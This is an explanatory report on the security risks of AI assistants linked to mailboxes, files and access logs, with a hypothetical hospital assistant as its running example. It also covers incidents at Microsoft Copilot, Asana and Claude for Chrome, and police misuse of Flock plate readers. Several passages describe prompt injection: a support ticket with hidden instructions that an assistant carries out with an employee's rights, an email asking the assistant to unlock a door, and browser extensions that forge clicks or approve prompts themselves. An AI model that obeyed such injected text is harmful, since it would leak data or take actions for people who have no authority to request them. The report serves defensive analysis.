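# Security vulnerabilities of AI systems connected to sensitive data

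## How AI systems are connected to sensitive data

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to answer questions from data it is given or can fetch. Many organisations now connect assistants to the systems that hold their most private records, including mailboxes, shared files, and logs of who signed in to which computer or whose badge opened which door. Some assistants, called agents, also take actions through tools, which are functions the model can call to search a mailbox, query a database or open a door. Agents often take several actions in a row without a person's approval. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that the term "agent" has no settled definition. The security problem begins when connecting an assistant to these systems gives a person or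 program more access than the organisation intended.

These links are common, and many use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. In July, the project behind the standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use the standard, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, but it is clearly in wide use.

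Companies that sell door locks and cameras have added AI to their products, as office software companies have. Acre Security, which makes badge-and-door systems, released a preview of an agent called Acre Via in March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Acre Security launches Acre Via AI assistant for physical access control systems* (2026), an operator can ask it how often doors have been forced open or tell it to change a cardholder's access, and a person must confirm any change before it takes effect. A rival, Brivo, sells an agent that locks down a building on a spoken or typed command, once the command is confirmed. In October, Brivo also opened its platform to outside AI assistants so that the firms that install its equipment can check on their customers' hardware, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026). At the industry's spring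 trade show in Las Vegas, ASIS International, the security professionals' association, found that many of the AI products on display were fairly simple tools for searching video in plain language.

### A hospital's site-security assistant

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a site-security assistant that reads badge records, camera feeds and staff email, and can open maintenance tickets and unlock doors. Guards and managers type questions to it. The designers included email because departments and contractors use it to announce deliveries and repairs. This assistant combines more systems than Acre's preview, which covers only the door system, but vendors already sell each component.

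| | Badge records | Camera feeds | Staff email | Tickets | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Last 24 hours | Live, public areas | Own mailbox | Open | Main entrance |
| Ward manager | None | None | Own mailbox | Open | Own ward |
| Security manager | Last 90 days | Live and recorded, all areas | Own mailbox | Open and close | All except pharmacy |
| Site-security assistant | Last 90 days | Live and recorded, all areas | All mailboxes | Open | All |

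The bottom row of the table shows the assistant's service account, which is an account assigned to software rather than to a person. The assistant can read every mailbox and unlock the pharmacy, and nobody else in the table can do either. It has this access because its installers wanted one account that would work for any user.

### What the model reads

A language model produces each output from what it learned in training and from its context window, the single sequence of text and images that it reads first, so it has no continuous view of the hospital. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, everything in a request counts towards that window: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), every message so far, documents, images, the results of earlier tool calls and the descriptions of the tools themselves. The output also counts as the model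 generates it. Current Claude models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and up to 600 images or PDF pages in one request. That is usually enough for a day of badge events from a large building together with several hundred emails.

The user types very little of the text that the model receives. Microsoft describes how this usually works in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, PowerPoint and its other office programs. The user enters a question, and the software looks up related emails, chats and documents, which the user does not choose. It then adds text from them to the question and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this step grounding, and limits the lookup to what the signed-in user is already allowed to open.

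A model's context window mixes text from sources with different levels of authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the usual order of precedence as the model's developer, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages, documents and anything else the tools return. According to Chu, most agents in practice trust text from the environment even though it ranks last. Developers train models to respect the ranking, but training only makes a model likely to obey the right party, whereas an operating system's file permissions block a forbidden read. Without that guarantee, models remain open to prompt injection, in which text or images make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

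### How output becomes an action

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model outputs a structured request as text, and an ordinary program determines what to do with it.

Suppose a night-shift guard at a hospital signs in to the hospital's AI application and asks why the loading-bay door keeps showing as open. The application builds a context window from the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the guard's question, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call instead of an answer. The call contains the name of a tool, in this case the badge search, and a set of arguments, in this case the door's number and the past six hours. The application then queries the badge database with the assistant's credentials and gets back a dozen rows.

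The application then calls the model again, sending the whole conversation with the rows added at the end. The model produces a second tool call, a search of staff email for the loading bay. One result is an email from a lock contractor to the facilities office, warning that the door's sensor is faulty. The application appends the email and runs the model a third time. The model produces a request to open a maintenance ticket, and the application opens one. On the fourth run, the output contains no tool call, only a message to the guard that the last person through was a porter at 1.52, that the sensor is known to be faulty, and that a ticket is open. The application stops looping and displays the message.

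Every action in that exchange passed through ordinary code, which could have refused it. That code can enforce a firm rule, such as no unlocking without a second person's approval, which no text in the context window can override. But the model chose what to request, and it drew on everything in the window, including a message from a contractor whom the hospital does not employ. Once fetched, that message stayed in the window for every later run.

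Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The model may search and read results several times before anything returns to the customer's application, so the application usually cannot check the calls before they run.

### Connectors, identity and permission

The model reaches the badge database through a connector, the software and credentials that link an AI assistant to another system's data or tools. The Model Context Protocol divides this work among three components. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, the host is the application the user interacts with, a server offers data and tools, and a client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. It also specifies that a server should receive only the context it needs,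 and should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. In the hospital, the email server therefore receives no information about badge queries. The servers are isolated from each other, but their results still enter the same context window, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the safety of such standards depends on how carefully people implement them.

The data a connector can reach depends largely on whose credentials it uses. Anthropic states that connectors for its own assistant normally inherit each person's permissions, so the assistant cannot open a file for someone who cannot open it in the source system. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach everything that credential can, and the hospital built its assistant this way. Administrators can restrict a connector further by setting each kind of action to always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked.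 These settings cannot give a person rights they lack in the source system.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever is making a request, from authorisation, which grants a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions and can be held accountable. When the guard signs in, the application authenticates the guard. When the application then queries the badge database, the database authenticates the assistant and checks the assistant's permissions. Both checks succeed, but neither establishes that the guard is allowed to see the record, and the database logs the request under the assistant's name only.

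The same paper gave the standard wording of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage an error or accident can do. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The assistant's access, as listed in the table, is hard to defend by this standard because it covers every mailbox, while finding notices about doors requires only the facilities mailbox and perhaps one or two others.

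A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so anything that crosses it needs to be checked. The hospital's badge database accepts new entries only from its own door readers, while its mail server accepts messages from anyone. The assistant receives results from both, but mainly the email results carry text across a trust boundary. Chu's survey finds that agents are weak at this point because they tend to treat whatever a tool returns as fact.

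### Access logs

An access log records who entered a system or a building and when. Computer sign-in records typically list the account name, time, device, network address and whether the attempt succeeded. Building badge records list the badge number, door, time and whether the door opened. Neither log quite proves who was there. For example, colleagues lend each other badges, so a badge record shows only that the badge was at the door. The door industry calls its products "access control", but from here on this report uses the term in its computing sense, for the rules that decide who may read or do what and the software that enforces them.

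Entries in either log can reveal a good deal about people once they are joined to other records. In SecurityInfoWatch's *When Access Control Gets a Brain*, Josh Dempsey, a sales executive at a security firm, points out that each badge is tied to an identity, a role, a department and a schedule, and suggests that a security director could soon ask in plain English which employees' movements have changed over the past 60 days. Dempsey sells to this market and writes as an enthusiast, but the technical point holds, since users can now ask in plain English what once required a database specialist. In a hospital, the answer might reveal who has started visiting the occupational health clinic, or who was near the union office before a strike vote.

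An audit log records what users and software did with data, so that someone can find misuse later. It is separate from the badge log, which shows that a nurse entered the pharmacy at 3.10. A manager's eleven questions to the assistant about that nurse in one week would be in the audit log.

### Wrong answers and vulnerabilities

Most mistakes that language models make are not security problems. If the assistant misreads a row and tells the guard that the porter came through at 1.25, the guard has a wrong time, but nobody has gained anything. A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone read, change or disrupt things they have no right to. It exists before anyone uses it, and the assistant can leak data even when its answers are accurate, for example by summarizing a mailbox for someone who has no right to read it.

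Accidents and attacks overlap once an AI assistant can act. Suppose a hospital's assistant confuses two door numbers and unlocks the pharmacy. No attacker was involved, and the mistake is the same kind as giving the wrong time, but the hospital had let the assistant unlock the pharmacy without anyone checking its output. The Frontier Model Forum counts both attacks and accidental harm of this sort as agent security, and excludes criminals' use of their own agents to attack others. Many of the same controls help with both accidents and attacks, but the two need different tests. An error rate measured on ordinary questions shows how often the assistant will slip by chance, but is a poor guide to how often it will fail when someone has studied it and chosen their words accordingly.

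### Five questions about one assistant

Security staff reviewing the hospital's assistant would have to ask five questions, and a good answer to one would do little to resolve the others.

An AI assistant connected to sensitive data can disclose it to people who are not allowed to see it. Suppose a guard learns through an assistant what a contractor wrote to the facilities office, although guards may read only their own mail. The assistant had permission to read the message and used it on behalf of someone who did not, so it may be what security engineers call a confused deputy.

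Someone with permission to read data can use it for a purpose that nobody approved. For example, a security manager is allowed to read 90 days of badge records to investigate incidents. If the manager instead uses them to work out which nurses arrive late, every permission check still passes.

It may be unclear whose instructions the model will follow. For example, the contractor's message might have included a line asking the assistant to unlock the loading bay. The guard would never have seen that line, but the model would have read it along with everything else.

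An AI system's access can depend on how it was set up. For example, an installer at a hospital might switch door unlocking to "always allow" for a demonstration and never change it back. The product would then be working as designed, and no one at the hospital could say who chose the setting or when.

An assistant's connections also include the people and systems that rely on its output. If the maintenance firm treats any ticket from the assistant as already approved by security, a false ticket will lead it to send a locksmith to unlock a door, even though the assistant didn't unlock the door itself.

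## Access beyond what the user is allowed

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described the problem through an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they let the compiler write to any file in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records.

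The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write a customer's output anywhere in the system directory, but some people had good reason to put files there. It could block the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for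 a given file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and knowing the file's name would not be enough to gain access.

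The hospital's assistant has the same flaw as the compiler. The mail server checked the rights of the assistant's service account instead of the guard's, so the guard learned what the contractor had written to the facilities office. The Tymshare customer had to know the name of the billing file, but the guard didn't need to know that the message existed, because the model chose what to search for. An honest user can therefore cause this kind of leak by accident.

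### Whose rights apply

Effective rights are the rights that decide whether a particular request succeeds. Let T be the set of actions the tool's account may take, U the set the user may take, and K the set the task requires. The assistant built by the hospital's installers has T as its effective rights. The alternative is U ∩ T ∩ K, the actions found in all three sets. The sets for the guard's question about the loading-bay door are as follows.

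| | Tool's account (T) | Guard (U) | Task (K) | U ∩ T ∩ K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge records | Last 90 days | Last 24 hours | Loading bay, last 6 hours | Loading bay, last 6 hours |
| Camera feeds | Live and recorded, all areas | Live, public areas | None | None |
| Staff email | All mailboxes | Own mailbox | Facilities mailbox | None |
| Tickets | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Doors | All | Main entrance | None | None |

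With T alone, a ward manager could obtain 90 days of badge records, and the security manager could have the assistant unlock the pharmacy, though neither has a right to that access. The intersection blocks both requests.

This also makes the assistant less useful to the guard. It can no longer draw on the facilities mailbox, so it can't report that the sensor is faulty, which was the most useful part of its answer. The hospital could fix this by creating a shared mailbox for delivery and repair notices and letting guards read it. Guards would then see the notices because the hospital had chosen to share them, and the rest of the facilities office's mail would stay private.

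Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines an application's effective permission, when it acts for a signed-in user, as the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do. If an administrator lets an application update every employee's profile, an ordinary employee who runs it still can't update a colleague's. The source system can enforce this limit if the application presents a credential issued for that user. A hospital that uses a service account instead has to write its own filter, and a bug in that filter could expose everything the account can reach.

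K is the hardest of the three sets to define, because people ask open-ended questions. The hospital could define a few kinds of task, such as a door alarm or a lost badge, with fixed limits for each. If the model picks the kind of task, misleading text in its context window might make it pick a broader one, but the resulting access still could not exceed U ∩ T.

Permissions can also be broader than their names suggest. According to Office365ITPros' *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work* (2026), Microsoft's permission for reading groups, Group.Read.All, also lets an application read the contents of every group the signed-in user belongs to. An application that needs only membership lists can sometimes use a narrower permission. Microsoft has been adding narrower permissions, including one that lets a program register new applications in an organisation's directory without giving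 it the much broader right to change existing ones, according to Office365ITPros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026).

Some jobs have no signed-in user, so there are no user permissions to apply. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls delegated access a poor choice for automation, and possibly for work across many people's data, such as backups. If the hospital's assistant compiles a report on forced doors at 5 a.m., it has to run on its own account. That account's access then needs to be small, perhaps only one day of door events, and the hospital needs to control who receives the report, because no user's permissions limited what went into it.

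The intersection also assumes that the assistant is carrying out the signed-in user's wishes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed a demonstrated attack on Atlassian, a support-desk software company, in which an outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks an AI assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's rights and puts data in the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Every permission check passes, but the checks use the employee's rights as U even though the request came from the outsider.

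### Checking permissions during a search

Assistants usually search an index, a copy of the text organised in advance for fast lookup, because searching every mailbox and folder for each question would be slow. The software can check permissions before or after it retrieves text from the index.

Checking permissions before retrieval restricts the search to items the user may open. This is quick, but the index needs its own copy of everyone's permissions. When the check comes after retrieval, the software searches everything, then discards results that the source system's current permissions don't allow the user to see. This takes longer and can leave little to work with. If the software takes the 20 best matches and the user may open only three of them, the assistant answers from those three, even if dozens of permitted matches ranked lower. Doing both is safer, with the index narrowing the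 search and the source system confirming access to the few items that remain.

The system has to finish checking whether the user is allowed to see a text before that text enters the context window, because the model may not follow an instruction to keep it private.

An index's copy of the permissions can go out of date. Suppose the hospital refreshes its index at midnight, and a ward manager leaves a disciplinary panel at ten in the morning. The document system removes the manager's access to the panel's files at once. If the assistant checks only the index, the manager could still learn what is in those files by asking it, for the next 14 hours.

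Permissions can also be current and still wrong. In Microsoft's example, Tom's application can read every file Tom can read, including files he created, files colleagues shared with him directly, and files he can open only because he belongs to a team or group. Many people therefore have access that nobody deliberately gave them. A hospital's personnel officer, for example, might save a spreadsheet of sickness absences in a folder that inherits its permissions from a site open to all staff. A porter could always have opened that file but would have had to come across it, whereas with an assistant the porter only has to ask who has been off sick most this year. The intersection rule does not prevent this, because the mistake is in the user's own permissions (U).

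Microsoft sells a partial remedy, Restricted Content Discovery, which lets administrators hide chosen sites from Copilot. This would make the spreadsheet harder to find, but the hospital would still have to correct the folder's permissions to stop the porter from opening the spreadsheet directly.

Records that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a guard is allowed to see badge records only for the last 24 hours. If the guard asks for them every evening and saves the answers, after 30 days the guard will have a month of records, though no single request exceeded the limit. Records can also be combined with public information. Badge records might show a nurse on the third floor at two o'clock every Tuesday, when the hospital's public website lists a fertility clinic there. Neither fact is confidential, but together they suggest something about the nurse's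 health.

A system that checks each record separately can't prevent this. The software would have to track what each user had already received, and even then it couldn't account for what the user could find elsewhere. The hospital could cap how many employees or days one person can ask about in a month. That would catch the guard, but it would also hinder a real investigation. It is a separate question whether a person with a right to the records has a good reason to ask for them.

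### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though customers had configured protections to prevent this. The customers had given the emails a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential", and had set a data loss prevention policy, a rule restricting what software may do with labelled material. Microsoft acknowledged in an advisory, quoted by Windows Central, that both were in place.

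Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports of the fault to 21 January. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, attributing the fault to a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. After the fix arrived, the site's author tested the policy by sending a labelled message about an invented Project Bunny and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Microsoft intended the policy to work this way, although the reply confirms that a message exists.

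Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the bug gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the affected emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says Copilot may also have read incoming emails quoted in sent replies, which the user would also have received. By contrast, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, calls the episode unauthorised access and a violation of privacy rights.

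Microsoft's account is more convincing on who saw what, and nothing published contradicts it. But customers had set the policy to keep certain text away from Copilot, whoever was asking, and Copilot processed it anyway. In terms of the intersection rule, U was correct, but the software did not enforce a limit on T. This fault did not let one employee read another's mail. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The settings had not changed, but they had no effect on these two folders.

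Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test because it holds every confidential message a user sends. It considers the fault less serious in Drafts, since nobody else has received those messages, but says Copilot should still have followed the policy. The settings were already correct, so a customer could not have prevented the fault by checking them. Sending a labelled test message and asking Copilot about it would have revealed the problem.

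### Other organisations' data in Asana

Asana sells project management software, and many companies keep their data on its shared service. On 1 May 2025 it released a connector that let AI assistants read and change that data. On 4 June it discovered that the connector could expose one customer's information to another customer's users. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the bug seems to date from the first release, which would make the exposure about five weeks long.

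Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana's connector failed to keep different companies' data separate, and the exposed data could have included task details, project information, comments and uploaded files. Asana has not explained the coding error, as Jessica Lyons reported for The Register, so it isn't clear which check failed. A service that many companies share needs to check both which company a request comes from and what the person making it may see within that company.

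This was an access-control failure as well as a fault in enforcement, because no customer had agreed to let other companies' users read its projects. It was more serious than the Copilot fault because the data could have reached people who had no other way to open it. It is unclear whether it did, but UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data or that an attacker had used the bug. Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack.

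However, Asana asked customers to review the data they had recently obtained through the connector and delete anything belonging to another organisation, and it offered them logs to help them check. It was therefore probably not sure that no data had passed between organisations. A user might not have noticed another company's task in an AI-written summary, so the lack of complaints is fairly weak evidence that nobody was shown one.

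Asana took the connector offline while it fixed the bug and notified customers on 16 June. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, reports that Asana reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. This gave customers a chance to decide whether to keep the connector.

### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant read and act on websites where the user is signed in. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another extension could trigger the assistant by faking a click.

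According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude's browser extension watches Anthropic's website, claude.ai, for clicks on a particular button. Each click carries the name of one of nine built-in tasks, and the extension opens Claude with the matching prompt. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this. Any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai could therefore create the button, click it and start one of the tasks.

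In the default mode, Claude still asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. It also found that the extension would skip permission checks if the web address of its own panel contained a certain setting. Only Claude's extension could build that address, so an attacker would have needed another bug to exploit this.

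The forged click closely matches Hardy's problem. An extension with access only to claude.ai is not allowed to read Gmail, but Claude is allowed to through the user's session and does so on that extension's behalf. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits less well because the attacker can only choose among prompts that Anthropic wrote. The weakness was in the Claude extension's ordinary code, and Manifold reproduced it with three different Claude models.

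The intersection rule gives little protection here. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that a browser agent has no credentials of its own and works inside sessions the user has already opened. T is therefore roughly everything the user can do on those sites, so U ∩ T is hardly smaller than U. The fixed list of nine tasks does limit K, but the attacker picks the task, so the extension needed to check who was making the request.

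Manifold demonstrated the flaw by running six lines of code on claude.ai and confirming that the extension accepted the fake click. The test proved that a script can start a task, but not that the mailbox's contents would reach the attacker. Starting a task can still do harm. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one of the nine tasks finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another can change sales records.

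Anthropic had already restricted outside requests to the nine tasks after the security company LayerX showed in the spring that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude any instruction. This was possible because Claude's extension trusted everything running on claude.ai, regardless of which program had put it there. The Hacker News considers the restriction a real improvement.

Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report, saying that LayerX's earlier one covered the same underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It also closed the report about the web address, arguing that the extension uses that setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found that it still had both weaknesses. A week later,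 Anthropic had neither patched them nor responded publicly. The extension became generally available on all paid plans at the end of August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

Other companies' products have had similar weaknesses. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that another firm, Forever Security, used a single extension to reach the AI features in five browser products, including Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Each product accepted commands from a web page that its vendor controlled, and the extension inserted its own code into that page. On Comet, it could read files on the user's computer. Google and Microsoft have fixed their products.

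In November, Forever Security showed that an approval step can fail too. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes an attack on Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude on their computers. Dispatch also accepted requests from a signed-in session on claude.ai and displayed its approval prompts on the same page. A browser extension running there could send a task as the user and then click "Allow" itself. Forever Security reported no real attacks. It says that Anthropic accepted the finding as valid in May, closed it as a duplicate of a problem Anthropic had already found, and said in October that it would retire Dispatch. In early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing subscribers could still use it.

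## Authorised access used for an unapproved purpose

Purpose limitation is the rule that people who collect or open data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Suppose the hospital's security manager, who may read badge records to investigate incidents, asks the AI assistant who came through the Ward 4 door between 6.45 and 7.15 each morning for the past month. The question is sensible if drugs went missing at the shift change, but it breaks the rule if the manager wants a list of nurses who arrive late.

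Access control can't distinguish requests made for approved purposes from those made for unapproved ones, because it checks who is asking, which record they want and which operation they want to perform on it, but not why. Limiting a request to the data its task needs doesn't solve this, because the person asking states the task. Even if they state it honestly, they can later use the data for something else. For example, a manager might open records to investigate a theft, notice who was late, and pass the names to a supervisor a week later.

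### Two ways to state the missing rule

Under purpose-based access control, each record carries a list of permitted purposes, each request states a purpose, and the software grants the request only if the two match. The hospital's badge records might permit "security investigation", which covers thefts and forced doors but not attendance. The hospital has to decide in advance what the records are for, and somebody can check the stated purpose later. But the software can only ask the user for the purpose, and the user may lie, or infer it from the user's job, which doesn't help when the manager who investigates thefts also wants to check punctuality.

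Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Sending badge times to the security manager for a theft inquiry may fit the hospital's norms, while sending the same times to a ward manager for a disciplinary hearing may not. The theory helps explain why people object to some uses of facts that were never secret, such as where a car was on a public road. It is harder to turn into software, because the terms often include a purpose, which a program cannot check as easily as the sender, the recipient or the kind of data.

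### Flock Safety's camera network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and store the number plate, make, colour, time and place in a searchable database. It has about 120,000 plate readers and contracts with more than 7,000 organisations, according to the security news site The Record. Its best-known customers are police departments, many of which must release records on request, so outsiders have been able to study how officers use the system. People with valid logins made most of the searches described here, which are a separate problem from the Flock camera feeds left open on the internet.

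Flock uses machine-learning models to read plates and retrains them every week as plate designs change, according to its chief executive in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Image recognition also lets officers search without a plate. Police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. The Convoy feature finds vehicles that travel together, and FreeForm searches for footage that matches a description typed in ordinary words. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found hundreds of searches for people, including one for a "person on skateboard".

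Officers can also search many agencies' cameras at once. In March 2025, police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for one Tennessee plate, giving the reason as "protest veh". Many of the worst known abuses involved only typing in a plate number. AI contributed to those mainly by reading the plates, which makes it cheap enough to keep a record of people's movements.

### What officers gave as their reasons

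Flock prompts officers for a reason when they search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF (2025) looked for reasons that mentioned protests or related terms and found hundreds of searches connected with protests, by more than 50 agencies. Officers often entered only "protest" as the reason.

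That is fewer than one search in 10,000, and some of those searches had a good explanation. For example, police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody meant to harm protesters. But officers gave vague reasons such as "investigation" or "suspect" for about 20% of all searches, or roughly 2.4 million, and nobody can classify these from the logs. Because the dataset shows only what officers typed, it can't establish how many searches had an improper purpose.

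In a later analysis, EFF found police using the cameras to check where schoolchildren live. Police at Buford City Schools in Georgia, which has about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches to verify residency between January 2025 and March 2026. These made up over half of all their plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. The district defended the searches as a way to deal with families who lie about their address. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 similar searches and said they were investigating forms they already suspected were false. Falsifying such a form may be a felony.

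These officers had their employers' backing, so whether their purpose was approved depends on who had to approve it. Buford approved of its own searches, but thousands of other agencies supplied the cameras, and most had presumably bought them to solve crimes. A log entry can also make a search look worse than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, recorded one search as "Employment Background", but their chief told EFF that the investigator had worded the entry badly. The search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, found during a background check.

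Some entries convey almost nothing. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against warrantless plate searches, obtained the reasons for 230,000 searches over two years. Three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed, according to Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader.)

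404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reported that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" in what they wrote, so that public records requests would not reveal sensitive information.

### A catalogue of misuse

The Institute for Justice also collects individual cases from news reports and public records, excluding those that involve cameras mounted on vehicles or used for speeding, red lights or tolls. Its list had more than 140 entries when it opened in August 2026 and has since grown to 279. Many concern officers who tracked partners or former partners. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts for allegedly running more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

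The total of 279 doesn't measure how often people misused authorised access. It includes cases where police stopped innocent drivers because a camera misread a plate, and many entries are allegations that no court has tested. An entry can cover a single officer or, in one case, more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by agencies outside California. One entry is EFF's protest analysis, so the two collections overlap. A few cases are failures of ordinary access control. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search while under suspension, and one in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login.

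The list can't be used to calculate a rate of abuse either, because it contains only cases that somebody found and made public. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reported that 57 of the first 170 incidents were in Georgia, which has about 3% of the US population. Somebody there may look harder for abuse or prosecute it more often, which seems likelier than Georgia's officers behaving worse than others.

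### The chance that an audit finds misuse

Software can't block a search based on a purpose it can't detect, so organisations usually record every search and review some of them afterwards. The chance of catching someone this way depends on the share of searches reviewed (a), the probability that a reviewer recognises an abusive search (d), and the number of abusive searches the person makes (k). Each abusive search goes undetected with probability 1 − ad. If the searches are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − ad)^k.

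Suppose a department reviews 1% of searches and its reviewers recognise half of the abusive ones they review. An officer who makes ten abusive searches then has about a 5% chance of being caught. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Abusive searches (k) | a = 1%, d = 5% | a = 1%, d = 50% | a = 10%, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
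| 100 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 600 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

The last row is realistic. According to the Institute for Justice, a police chief in Georgia tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Even a 1% review should usually catch misuse on that scale, if reviewers can recognise it. An officer who made 10,000 abusive searches would have an even chance of escaping detection only if ad were about 0.00007, which is close to no review at all.

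Recognising misuse is probably the bigger problem. A search for an ex-partner with the reason "inv" looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and a reviewer who accepts it once will probably accept it every time. The searches are then not independent, so the formula overestimates the chance of detection. It underestimates that chance if the reviewer sorts the log by plate, because 600 searches for one car stand out even when each looks ordinary.

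Reviewers have missed searches that were much easier to recognise. In a study of logs from June 2024 to October 2025, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had given terms for Romani people, including a slur, as reasons for hundreds of searches. In many cases, the agencies mentioned no crime. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of departments, and apparently none objected.

Van Pelt, a critic who runs the website HaveIBeenFlocked, estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2025) that a department that shares its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. Reviewing a 1% sample at one minute per search would take 25 hours.

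Checking a small department's own officers is much easier. In December 2025, police in East Palo Alto, California, ran 739 searches. The investigator who audited them reported that all had valid case numbers and reasons (Peardon, 2025, *Monthly Flock audit*). This check is useful, but a valid case number proves only that the case exists. A reviewer has to open the case file to find out whether the car searched for had anything to do with the case.

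### Names and plates removed from shared logs

Until December 2025, a department could see which outside officers had searched its Flock cameras and which plates they had looked for. Flock then removed the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description and the typed reason from these shared logs. It kept the searching agency's name, the date, the type of offence and an identifier for each search. In an email to customers, Colwell (2025), a Flock executive, said the change would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

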